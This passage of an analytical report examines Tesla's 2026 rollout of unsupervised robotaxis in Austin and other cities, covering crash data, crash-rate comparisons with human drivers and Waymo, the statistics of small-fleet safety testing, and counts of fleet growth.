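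Futurism repeated the story in firmer terms. Landymore's article, *Tesla Quietly Pauses Its "Unsupervised" Robotaxi Rides as Reality Sets In*, relied on Electrek and Moss, so it adds no independent evidence of a pause. The text is fairer than the headline, because Landymore writes that the rides seem to have stopped after the storm and that Tesla had announced no change to the service.

That same afternoon, according to MarketBeat, Elluswamy told shareholders that "the service continues today," which contradicts the idea that Tesla had stopped. Musk said cars with no monitor and no follow car were operating in Austin "right now." He can't have meant that very literally, since it was about 5 p.m. in Austin and the unsupervised cars had probably finished for the day.

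Both men had an interest in saying the launch was going well. Neither mentioned a customer who had ridden without a monitor since the storm, so their statements could be true even if the cars had driven empty that week. But executives who make false claims on an earnings call risk trouble with shareholders and regulators, so Elluswamy's plain statement deserves more weight than one of Musk's posts.

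Moss's eventual ride is better evidence than anything said on the call. He got it without any help from Tesla that we know of, probably within days of Electrek's article. According to the February status check that covers his ride, the unsupervised rides "stopped" and very few have been available since. The shortage is believable, but a complete stop can have lasted only a few days, and the ice storm accounts for much of that time.

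Moss's experience also counts against Gizmodo's theory that Tesla was saving the rides for loyal influencers. He was a famous Tesla enthusiast who was posting about his search every day, and Tesla celebrated his cross-country drive on its website two months later. If the company had been choosing riders for publicity, he would have been an obvious choice, and one early unsupervised ride would have prevented a week of embarrassing posts. Tesla might still have favoured people it knew better, such as the former engineer who took the first known ride. But Moss's 58 failures fit Musk's description of "randomly selected" rides better than they fit Gizmodo's theory.

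## Did the safety evidence support a gradual start?

The evidence supported going slowly, but it didn't show that even a few cars were ready to run without monitors. By launch day the public knew of eight or nine crashes in Austin, all with a monitor aboard, and most turned out to be minor. But nobody outside Tesla knew how many crashes the monitors had prevented, and it would take decades of driving by one or two cars to show that they crash less often than people do.

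### Tesla's reasons for going slowly

On the 28 January earnings call, Musk and Elluswamy said Tesla was being cautious to avoid injuries, check difficult intersections and work through rare failures. Musk added that Tesla was "just being paranoid about safety," according to MarketBeat.

The best reason for a gradual start is that a failure that is rare in a small fleet becomes frequent in a large one. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 20,000 miles. Five cars that each drive 100 miles a day would make one such mistake every 40 days, and Tesla could fix the cause before the next one. Five hundred cars would make two or three a day.

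Musk's plan to reduce monitoring as each software version proved safer depended on Tesla being able to measure safety, which it probably could. Elluswamy said on the call that "we had all the metrics" because the fleet was large, and these presumably included how often monitors intervened. Tesla could also have replayed each intervention in a simulator to estimate whether the car would have hit something. But it published neither its intervention rate nor the standard a version had to meet to run without monitors in the car, so outsiders had to rely on crash reports.

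### The crashes known in January

A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla's Austin service faced stricter reporting rules because the supervisor had moved out of the driver's seat, according to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*.

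By launch day, Electrek had counted at least eight crashes, while Bloomberg News counted nine in six months. A week later, the Electrek article *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* also listed nine: three in July, four in September, and one each in October and November.

The public could see only a few details of each crash, such as the month, the speed and what the car had collided with. Tesla had redacted every description of what happened as confidential business information, the only company in the federal data to do so. Readers could learn that a robotaxi had collided with a cyclist, for example, but not who had hit whom.

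Five more crashes from December and the first half of January appeared in NHTSA's data in February. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) puts all five within six weeks. At the fleet's average of about 4,100 paid miles a day, that is one crash every 34,000 miles, compared with roughly one every 45,000 earlier. The difference could easily be due to chance. But Tesla must have known about most of these crashes when it removed the first monitors, and they gave it no reason to think its record was improving.

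### How Electrek reached one crash per 55,000 miles

Electrek divided the miles Tesla had disclosed by the number of crashes it had reported. The result stayed nearly the same across Electrek's articles, although the mileage and crash counts changed.

| Source and date | Crashes | Miles | Stated miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaEV, autumn 2025 | 4 | 250,000 | 62,500 |
| Electrek, 22 January | 8 | 250,000 | about 60,000 |
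| Electrek, 29 January | 9 | 500,000 | about 55,000 |
| Electrek, 17 February | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 |

The crash rate Electrek published on launch day is a mistake. Eight crashes in 250,000 miles is one every 31,000 miles, so Electrek made Tesla's record look almost twice as good as Electrek's own numbers implied. It had probably kept a rate from when only four crashes were known.

The mileage is also uncertain. In January, Electrek read a Tesla chart as showing 500,000 miles by November. According to *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (DSHR's Blog, 2026), Electrek used 700,000 for the same month in February and added 100,000 to estimate the total by mid-January. The two November figures can't both be right, and Robotaxi Tracker lists Tesla's official Austin total as only 650,000 paid miles by 28 January.

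Electrek's larger mileage figure may include Bay Area miles, which would make the crash rate look too low because all the crashes it counted were in Austin. There had been 15 of these crashes by the end of January, or about one every 43,000 miles if the total is 650,000 miles.

But that calculation is unfair to Tesla, because it uses only paid miles. Robotaxis also drive empty to reach the next rider or to charge, and at least nine of the 17 crashes Tesla reported up to March happened with no passenger in the car.

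Tesla hasn't published its empty miles. Awad Abdelhalim of the MIT Transit Lab found that about 44% of Waymo's miles were empty, according to a reader's comment on DSHR's Blog. If Tesla's share was the same, its cars had driven about 1.16 million miles by late January, or 77,000 miles per reported crash. Electrek's figure of 55,000 falls between the two estimates, so it is a reasonable estimate of miles per reported crash, though partly by luck.

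### What the withheld descriptions showed

In May 2026 Tesla refiled all 17 crash reports with the descriptions visible. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces them and sorts them by cause. Other road users caused eight of the crashes, and remote operators who were driving the cars caused two. In the other seven, the software was driving when the car touched something.

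Most of the 17 collisions were very minor. The Tesla was standing still in six of them, and only three happened at more than 10 miles per hour. In the collision with a cyclist, a pedicab clipped the mirror of a robotaxi waiting at a red light.

Two of the software's seven contacts might have happened to any driver, since one involved a dog that ran into the road and another began with a puncture. The other five look like plain mistakes by the software, which reversed into a wooden pole, touched a curb while parking, scraped a parked tow truck, clipped a trailer hitch and drove into a metal chain at the entrance to a parking lot.

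Two of the crashes caused minor injuries. In one, an SUV hit a robotaxi from behind as it crept forward at 2 miles per hour, injuring the safety monitor. In the other, a remote operator drove a robotaxi into a fence.

Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* accepted that most of the crashes were not the software's fault and called Tesla's long secrecy "a self-inflicted wound." That seems right, because secrecy usually suggests that a company is hiding something bad, and the details made Tesla look better than the crash count alone had.

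The crash descriptions are still weak evidence that the cars could drive alone. A monitor is more likely to stop a car heading for something large at speed than to notice a mirror about to touch a tow truck. The record therefore mostly contains crashes that monitors couldn't prevent or didn't think worth preventing, and it leaves out any dangerous mistakes that they did prevent.

### Are human drivers a fair comparison?

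Electrek compared Tesla's crash rate with that of American drivers, who have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, and found that the robotaxis' rate was nine times as high. It then estimated that people have a crash of any kind about every 200,000 miles, which lowers the ratio to a little under four.

In February, Electrek used Tesla's benchmarks of one minor collision every 229,000 miles and one major collision every 699,000 miles. Electrek applies these figures to the average American driver, while Fortune (2026) suggests that they describe people driving Teslas. Fortune calculated that a person driving a Tesla would have about four minor collisions in 800,000 miles, compared with the robotaxis' 14 crashes.

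The comparison using the 500,000-mile figure is the worst of these. People don't call the police when a pedicab brushes their mirror or a tire touches a curb while parking, but Tesla reported both to the government. Leaving out crashes that other people caused wouldn't fix the comparison, because the human average also includes crashes that the driver didn't cause.

Waymo's record shows that the comparison is misleading. On launch day, Electrek wrote that Waymo crashed about once every 98,600 miles. By the 500,000-mile standard Electrek used against Tesla, Waymo's cars would crash about five times as often as a human driver. Yet the same article says Waymo's data show its cars are safer than humans, so Electrek did not apply the standard consistently.

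Tesla's cars mostly drove on city streets, where crashes are more common per mile than on highways, so a national average is too demanding a standard. DSHR's Blog argues for a stricter one, because Tesla runs a taxi service and a New York study found that taxi and livery drivers crash a third less often than other drivers. It concludes that Tesla's robotaxis were six times worse than taxis, but this figure combines a New York ratio with a benchmark for minor collisions, which Tesla may define differently.

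Waymo is a better comparison than any of these because it reports crashes under the same federal order. Tesla's rate of one crash per 43,000 to 77,000 miles looks worse than Waymo's one per 98,600, though with only 15 Tesla crashes, the gap at the upper end of the range could be due to chance. But Tesla had an employee in every car to prevent crashes, and Waymo did not. Electrek argued in March that the software's crash rate without those employees must therefore be even worse than the reported rate, which is very likely true. The size of that difference is the most important figure Tesla has not disclosed.

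### What a few cars can prove

A statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows how little a few cars can prove about safety.

Suppose a car crashes on average once every *m* miles, and crashes are independent. The chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is then e^(−n/m), which falls to 5% when *n* is about three times *m*. So if Tesla's cars drive about three times the benchmark's average distance between crashes without crashing, Tesla can be 95% confident that their true crash rate is lower than the benchmark.

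Tesla would need to drive 1.5 million miles without a crash to show that its cars crash less than once every 500,000 miles. Five cars each driving 100 miles a day would take 3,000 days, or more than eight years, to cover that distance.

| Benchmark, in miles per crash | Crash-free miles needed | Time with 5 cars | Time with 200 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57,000 (Electrek's estimate for Tesla with monitors) | 171,000 | 342 days | 9 days |
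| 229,000 (Tesla's figure for minor collisions) | 687,000 | 1,374 days | 34 days |
| 500,000 (police-reported crashes) | 1.5 million | 3,000 days | 75 days |
| 699,000 (Tesla's figure for major collisions) | 2.1 million | 4,194 days | 105 days |

Even five cars is generous for January, and the one or two that Tesla probably had would have needed decades.

A single crash raises the requirement from 1.5 million miles to about 2.4 million. If Tesla judges each software version separately, as Musk's remark about monitoring implies, miles driven on an old version count for less, and a small fleet will never finish testing one version before the next arrives.

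A few cars can quickly reveal very bad software. Volunteers who track the version of FSD that Tesla sells to customers recorded a critical disengagement, where the driver had to take over to prevent something serious, about once every 869 miles in cities. The figure comes from the writer Will Lockett, quoted in another comment on DSHR's Blog. If the robotaxis had crashed that often, a fleet of five would have had a crash about every two days, and Tesla would have known within a week that it had made a mistake.

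So Tesla could not have proved that its unsupervised cars were safe before it expanded. It had to add cars while still uncertain, and use the monitored fleet's record to judge whether the risk was acceptable. This is a good argument for expanding in small steps. It also means that a few weeks without incident in Austin were no evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers.

### Crashes without a monitor

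None of the 17 crashes up to March involved an unsupervised car. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, dates the first driverless crashes in the federal data to May. It counts three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The totals are 24 crashes without a monitor and 19 with one.

In July Elluswamy told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident. He said any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary," according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Even if the record had been perfect, the rule of three would show only, with 95% confidence, that notable incidents happen less than once every 127,000 miles.

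Elluswamy's description of the incidents was also wrong, if Fox Business reported it correctly. Two days earlier, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) had described two crashes from May that don't match his description. In Houston, a remote operator drove a car into a tree stump. In Dallas, a car turned into a parking lot at 5 miles per hour and hit a metal chain. Both cars were almost certainly unsupervised, because Tesla opened in those cities without monitors and Electrek lists three crashes in May, the same number that Motorhead counts as driverless.

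The Dallas crash also casts some doubt on Elluswamy's statement in January that Tesla had worked through a long tail of issues by the end of 2025. One of Tesla's cars had hit a chain in the same way in Austin eight months before the Dallas crash. Neither crash hurt anyone, but a repeated mistake suggests a bigger problem with the software than a new one does.

The evidence from mid-June to mid-July was more favorable to Tesla. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, reports only two incidents involving unsupervised cars in that period, both caused by human drivers who hit a stationary Tesla.

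The unsupervised cars had more crashes after Elluswamy's July statement because many more of them were driving, but by Motorhead's own figures they crashed less often per mile. Motorhead nevertheless describes the crashes of August and September as a surge and says that robotaxi crashes grew faster than miles. It puts the unsupervised cars' total at nearly 2 million miles through September, so they drove about 1.6 million of those after the July statement. They had six to nine crashes in the first 380,000 miles, or one every 42,000 to 63,000, and 15 to 18 in the next 1.6 million, or one every 89,000 to 107,000.

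Over the whole period, the unsupervised cars had about one reported crash every 83,000 miles. That rate is close to the one Electrek gave for Waymo, no worse than Tesla's record with monitors, and considerably better than critics had reason to expect in January. The comparison with the monitored cars is rough, though, because the unsupervised cars used newer software and may have driven easier streets.

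Some of these crashes caused harm. In September a Model Y in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 miles per hour with two riders inside, and one said they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. By November NHTSA had also recorded eight crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's new two-seat robotaxi, four with no driver and four with a human supervisor, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. One crash in Austin, at 5 miles per hour, caused a minor injury that needed hospital care.

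### How Waymo removed its drivers

Waymo also removed its safety drivers in stages. Its paid service began in the Phoenix area in late 2018 with employees still at the wheel, although Bloomberg News dates Waymo's first driverless rides to that time. Waymo tried rides without the employees on a small group of customers before opening them to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020.

Waymo took almost two years to get from its first paid rides to a driverless service that anyone in the area could use. Tesla reached its first unsupervised public rides in seven months, but with so few cars that almost nobody could get a ride. It is more useful to compare Tesla's launch with Waymo's trial group, in which Waymo also carried a few passengers without a driver while keeping drivers in most of its cars.

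Waymo prepared with safety drivers who had a steering wheel and pedals, so they could do more to prevent a crash than a Tesla monitor in the passenger seat. Waymo also gave the government full descriptions of its crashes, while Tesla was still withholding its own when it removed the first monitors. But Tesla could learn from the many customers who already used FSD, and Waymo had no equivalent group.

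Waymo started gradually too. This also weakens Lambert's launch-day argument in Electrek that a gradual start counted against Tesla's software, because he holds up Waymo as the company that did this properly.

### Caution or publicity?

Lambert gave two interpretations on launch day. The charitable one was that Tesla was gathering data in a controlled way before expanding. The cynical one, which he favoured, was that Tesla wanted to claim it had unsupervised robotaxis while nearly all its cars kept their monitors. He thought the truth was "probably somewhere in between."

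The best evidence that Tesla was being cautious is how slowly it expanded after the launch. Electrek reported that Tesla was still running a single unsupervised car at a time in mid-March. A company that cared only about headlines would probably have expanded sooner, since slow growth was embarrassing for Musk after his forecasts. In the spring Musk said that "making sure things are completely safe" was the main bottleneck, according to Teslarati, and in the summer he again called safety the "constraint," according to *More On Robotaxis* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). 刘 reported in June that Musk was waiting for version 15 of FSD before adding many more cars.

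The argument that Tesla launched for publicity rests on its decision to carry the public at all. Tesla had been running empty cars and employee rides in Austin since December, and could have collected the same driving data by continuing them. Carrying paying passengers gave it some experience of pickups and customer behaviour, but added almost no evidence about crashes. It also let Tesla announce a launch three weeks after Musk's missed deadline and six days before an earnings call.

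Caution explains why Tesla used so few cars, but publicity better explains why members of the public were riding in them in the week of 22 January. If Tesla published how often monitors had to intervene during the autumn and winter, and the rate had fallen sharply before that date, the data would show that the company had a good safety reason to start when it did.

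## Did the share of unsupervised cars rise as Tesla said?

Yes, although it took more than six months. In late January, one or two of Tesla's roughly 45 Austin robotaxis ran without a monitor. By mid-August, apparently all of them did, and the fleet was slightly larger. In between, the number of unsupervised cars on the road fell at least once and hardly changed for weeks at a time.

### Eight cars seen, one still running

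Robotaxi Tracker had identified eight unsupervised cars by early March, but only one was still running. Molla reported that the other seven had last been seen about three weeks earlier, and concluded that the number on the road was largely unchanged since the launch or possibly down.

The Jefferies analysts got two unsupervised rides out of 15 around the same time, which is surprisingly many. If one car in 45 had no monitor and each ride was an independent draw, the chance of getting at least two unsupervised rides in 15 would be about 4%. The analysts may have been lucky, mostly booked short daytime trips inside the unsupervised zone, or got the same car twice in a row.

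Jalopnik later reported that Tesla seemed to have cut its unsupervised fleet from eight cars to four, out of 37 robotaxis in Austin. At least four of the eight had not been seen for 30 days. Seven had already been missing for about three weeks when Molla wrote, so most of them would have reached 30 days about ten days later. Tesla therefore seems to have parked them in the first half of February, about a month before the drop appeared in the count.

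At the end of March, Electrek estimated from social media sightings that Tesla had four to eight unsupervised cars, with only a few running at the same time. The whole Austin fleet was 37 to 42 cars, so the unsupervised share was about 10% to 22%, clearly higher than in January. Electrek called the operation "a technology demonstration" rather than a business, which was fair for a fleet that size.

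### From April to the metro-wide zone

The number grew quickly in April. *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin* (Miller, 2026) reports 19 unsupervised cars for that month, a figure other outlets don't repeat. Quartz reports a "cumulative high" of 25 for late April. Both figures could be right if 25 cars had run without a monitor at some point and 19 were still doing so.

On 13 May, CleanTechnica found 27 unsupervised cars in Austin on Robotaxi Tracker. Three weeks later the site showed 20. Tesla doesn't seem to have moved the missing cars to its other Texas cities. The site showed 12 unsupervised cars outside Austin in mid-May, and by early June Quartz counted nine, three in Dallas and six in Houston.

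Some of this drop may come from comparing cumulative and active counts. The mid-May total of 27 seems to continue the cumulative count, which was 25 in late April, while June's 20 is close to April's 19 active cars. If so, the active fleet in Austin was roughly flat for six weeks. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) instead reported that the active count fell in May, but growth had stopped in either case.

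On 3 June, Tesla opened the whole metro area to unsupervised cars, including suburbs such as Pflugerville and Manor. It also more than doubled the service area, from 243 square miles to at least 486. With about 20 unsupervised cars, there was one for every 24 square miles or more.

Austin officials said Tesla had roughly 50 vehicles in the city, according to ARY News' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin*. Twenty unsupervised cars out of 50 is about 40%, which is the best estimate of the share in early June. But the figure of 50 is hard to reconcile with the state's count a few days earlier, which listed only 42 Tesla robotaxis in all of Texas.

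One possible explanation is that Tesla hadn't registered the cars that still carried monitors. Quartz (2026) reports that operators on the register must certify that their vehicles reach Level 4, and that Tesla hasn't explained how it decided that its cars do. Around the same time, InsideEVs reported that Robotaxi Tracker listed 39 unsupervised Teslas in Texas, close to the official 42. Alternatively, the officials' figure may have been rough.

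The table separates unsupervised cars ever seen in Austin from those recently active. The active figures aren't all counted the same way. For example, the single car in early March had appeared in the past week, while the four in mid-March had appeared in the past 30 days.

| Date in 2026 | Unsupervised cars ever seen | Unsupervised cars active | All Austin robotaxis | Unsupervised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
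| Late January | 1–2 | 1–2 | about 45 | 2–4% |
| Early March | 8 | 1 | about 45 | 2% |
| Around mid-March | 8 | 4 | 37 | 11% |
| 31 March | unknown | 4–8 | 37–42 | 10–22% |
| Late April | 25 | 19 | unknown | unknown |
| Early June | unknown | about 20 | about 50 | about 40% |
| Mid-August | 94 | at least 54 | at least 54 | about 100% |

The figure of 94 comes from an 18 August post, quoted by Bonk, in which a rider called a new licence plate in Austin "the 94th unsupervised one." The count may include cars from other cities.

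### When the monitors left

Tesla almost certainly removed the last safety monitors from its Austin cars in early August, though several accounts give an earlier date. InsideEVs wrote that Tesla "ditched the safety monitors for its Austin fleet" in January, and Quartz's article on the Texas register also gives that month. Tesla had removed them from only one or two cars in January, and Electrek found at the end of March that the vast majority still had monitors.

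Dating the change to June is a more common mistake. On 22 June, the service's first anniversary, Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Turns 1. Here’s How Far It’s Actually Come* (2026) reported that Tesla had removed the monitors "entirely earlier this year." BASENOR's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells Tesla accessories, drew the same conclusion from a post on X by Sawyer Merritt.

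The mistake probably began with Tesla's 3 June announcement, "Unsupervised Robotaxi now in the entire Austin Metro area." This means that cars without a monitor could drive anywhere in the metro area, not that every car was running without one. Counts from that week suggest that more than half still had a monitor.

Tesla's own reports don't settle the date. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), from July, describes Austin as "Ramping Unsupervised," but that label doesn't show whether any cars still had monitors. Tesla had used it for Austin in April, when most cars there probably had monitors, and for Dallas and Houston, where it had opened without them.

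The best evidence is the ride log kept by Robotaxi Tracker. Around 20 August, McKanna told The Verge that Austin had "seemingly stopped supervised rides for a couple weeks now," according to The Next Web. That would put the end of supervised rides at about 6 August. If they had ended in June, the gap in the log would have been about two months.

McKanna interned with Tesla's robotaxi team that summer, which is a good reason to look for other evidence. Riders on Reddit and X also reported that the monitors were gone. However, a few monitored cars may have carried passengers who didn't log their rides.

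### Did Tesla add driverless cars or remove monitored ones?

Parking monitored cars also raises the unsupervised share, but this had only a small effect in the spring. By the time Jalopnik counted four unsupervised cars, the fleet had shrunk from 45 to 37, so they made up 11% of it instead of 9%. The increase from one or two unsupervised cars to four had a much larger effect.

Between June and August, Tesla mostly converted monitored cars to unsupervised ones. Riders logged trips in 54 different cars over two weeks, all of them unsupervised. If Tesla had only parked the 30 or so cars that still had monitors, about 20 robotaxis would have been left in Austin. McKanna also noticed that cars whose licence plates were once marked as supervised were now giving unsupervised rides. The fleet stayed about the same size after Tesla removed the employees from the cars, so riders did get more driverless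 service.

The change was less sudden than it looked, because Robotaxi Tracker had been missing cars. A week before McKanna's announcement, the site showed 28 active unsupervised cars across six markets in Texas and Florida. McKanna then corrected some lagging data and found nearly twice that number in Austin alone. The lagging data may also explain reports that the Austin fleet had shrunk to around 17 cars over the summer.

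Tesla's mileage supports the higher count. Its unsupervised total rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than one million by 3 September, or about 14,400 miles a day, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. To cover that distance, 28 cars would each have had to drive more than 500 miles a day, averaging over 20 miles per hour without stopping. At the roughly 190 miles a day that a Waymo car averages, Tesla would have needed about 76 cars. That is close to McKanna's revised count of 54 in Austin plus roughly 30 in Dallas and Houston.

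### Cybercabs and the autumn growth

Tesla added its first Cybercabs to the Austin service on 3 September. Fortune (2026) reported that dozens went out that day, without steering wheels or brake pedals. The state register then listed 420 Teslas, including 45 Cybercabs, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

The Cybercab makes it much harder for Tesla to go back to a mixed fleet. If a Model Y's software gets worse after an update, Tesla can put an employee back behind the wheel, but a production Cybercab has no steering wheel, and an employee who rode along would take one of its two seats.

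By 21 October the register had 811 Teslas, 449 of them Cybercabs. On 10 November Tesla passed Waymo in Texas for the first time, with 1,302 registered cars to Waymo's 1,297. On 4 December Tesla had 1,958 registered cars, 1,224 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys.

The register lists cars that Tesla is allowed to run without a driver, and many of them may not have carried a passenger yet. Tesla added 200 Cybercabs on a single day in November, for example. The register also covers the whole state, so it doesn't show how many of the cars were in Austin.

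Mileage gives a better idea of how many cars were in use. Tesla's unsupervised total passed 3.3 million miles in October and had reached 10 million by the shareholder meeting on 3 December, the latter figure according to the Chinese car-news site 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). If the October figure dates from Tesla's results on the 21st, the cars drove about 156,000 miles a day in between. At Waymo's average daily mileage per car, that would take around 820 cars across Texas and Florida. This rough estimate suggests that much of the registered fleet was in use, but also that a large part was not.

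For one week in October, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's. Lambert (2026) notes in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo still drove seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally. Even so, the Austin result was a change from March, when Tesla was running a handful of driverless cars in the city and Waymo was running more than 100.

### The January forecasts

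In January, Musk forecast that autonomy would increase dramatically every month. He was wrong about February, when Tesla parked most of its unsupervised cars in Austin, and about May, when the number there stopped growing.

His other forecast, that the fleet would "double every month," was much too high for the company's entire fleet. Doubling every month means growing eightfold in a quarter, but Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that paid miles, including those in the Bay Area, nearly doubled over the first quarter.

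The forecast is surprisingly accurate at first if it's applied only to the unsupervised cars. A fleet of two cars in late January that doubled every month would reach 8 by late March, 16 by late April and 32 by late May. Tesla had 4 to 8 at the end of March, around 20 in Austin in late April and about 30 across Texas in early June. It then fell behind. McKanna's revised August count was about 84 in Texas, while monthly doubling would have produced more than 150.

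A fleet that doubled every month would have reached 256 cars in late August. The unsupervised fleet had largely caught up with that pace by early September, when The Texas Tribune reported more than 200 cars across Texas and Florida. By late November the doubling would bring the fleet to 2,048 cars, close to the 1,958 on the Texas register, but the estimate based on mileage is less than half of that. Rapid growth is also easy for a while when a fleet starts very small.

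In July, before most of this growth, Tesla's executives sounded less confident than they had a year earlier. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* describes a "more guarded tone" and a slower rollout than expected. Paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, but only 380,000 of those, about 15%, were without a monitor. Elluswamy nevertheless called the growth "literally exponential," according to Smart Cities Dive.

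Musk said on the same call that miles were growing by more than 10% a week, according to the transcript on AllMind AI. That understated the growth in unsupervised miles, which was about 20% a week. Their daily average more than tripled between August and late September, and more than tripled again by mid-November.

Critics also misjudged how the autumn would go. On 31 May, EVXL predicted that Tesla would not have 1,000 active unsupervised robotaxis in Texas by the end of the year, because the fleet would have to grow fiftyfold in seven months. The forecast was reasonable at the time and may still prove correct, but by December it was in real doubt because Tesla had registered almost 2,000 cars.

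### Dallas, Houston and Florida

Tesla doesn't seem to have used a mixed fleet again. It opened with unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April, and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. Tesla listed Miami only as "Preparations Underway" in its April report and said in its July report that rides there launched unsupervised. The Next Web, however, writes that Tesla "dropped the safety monitor in Miami in July," which might suggest that a monitored service came first.

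Tesla had no existing service in these cities and started with a few driverless cars and no monitored ones. Doing this in Austin would probably have been harder, because parking the monitored cars in January would have closed most of a service that people already used. In the new cities, Tesla could also rely on what its software had learned in Austin, although streets and local driving habits differ.

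The drawback was that riders in the new cities had no backup when the driverless cars were busy or Tesla had to withdraw them. Dallas still had only three driverless cars seven weeks after service began there. The Standard reported in July that service outside Austin was often limited to outlying areas.

Fort Worth and San Antonio followed in November, and on 12 November Tesla extended service to 24 hours a day in all eight cities. Public Cybercab rides began in Dallas a week later, and Tesla planned to start them in Miami in December, according to 新浪汽车. Musk named Las Vegas and Arizona as the next places for the Cybercab.

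The Bay Area is the exception, since every Tesla robotaxi there still has a driver. If Elluswamy meant Tesla's whole fleet when he spoke in January, the share of unsupervised cars has risen a great deal but has not reached 100%.

### Did riders wait less?

Riders still faced long waits in the first half of the year. In late February, Jefferies found that Tesla's robotaxis were cheaper than Waymo's cars and ordinary Ubers in the same area but had notably longer waits and trips, Molla reported. In early June, customers sometimes waited more than 30 minutes, according to ARY News.

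CleanTechnica worried that the June expansion would make this worse, because Tesla was spreading about the same number of cars over twice the area. With roughly 50 cars in at least 486 square miles, Austin had about one robotaxi for every ten square miles, compared with one for every five and a half in January. Unsupervised cars could now take riders almost anywhere in the city, but on average they had to drive further to pick them up.

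Removing the last monitors in August didn't solve this either, since Tesla was mostly converting cars it already had. Passengers still complained about long waits in September, the Cybercab's first month in Austin. The later growth should have helped if Tesla put enough of the new cars where people were trying to book them.
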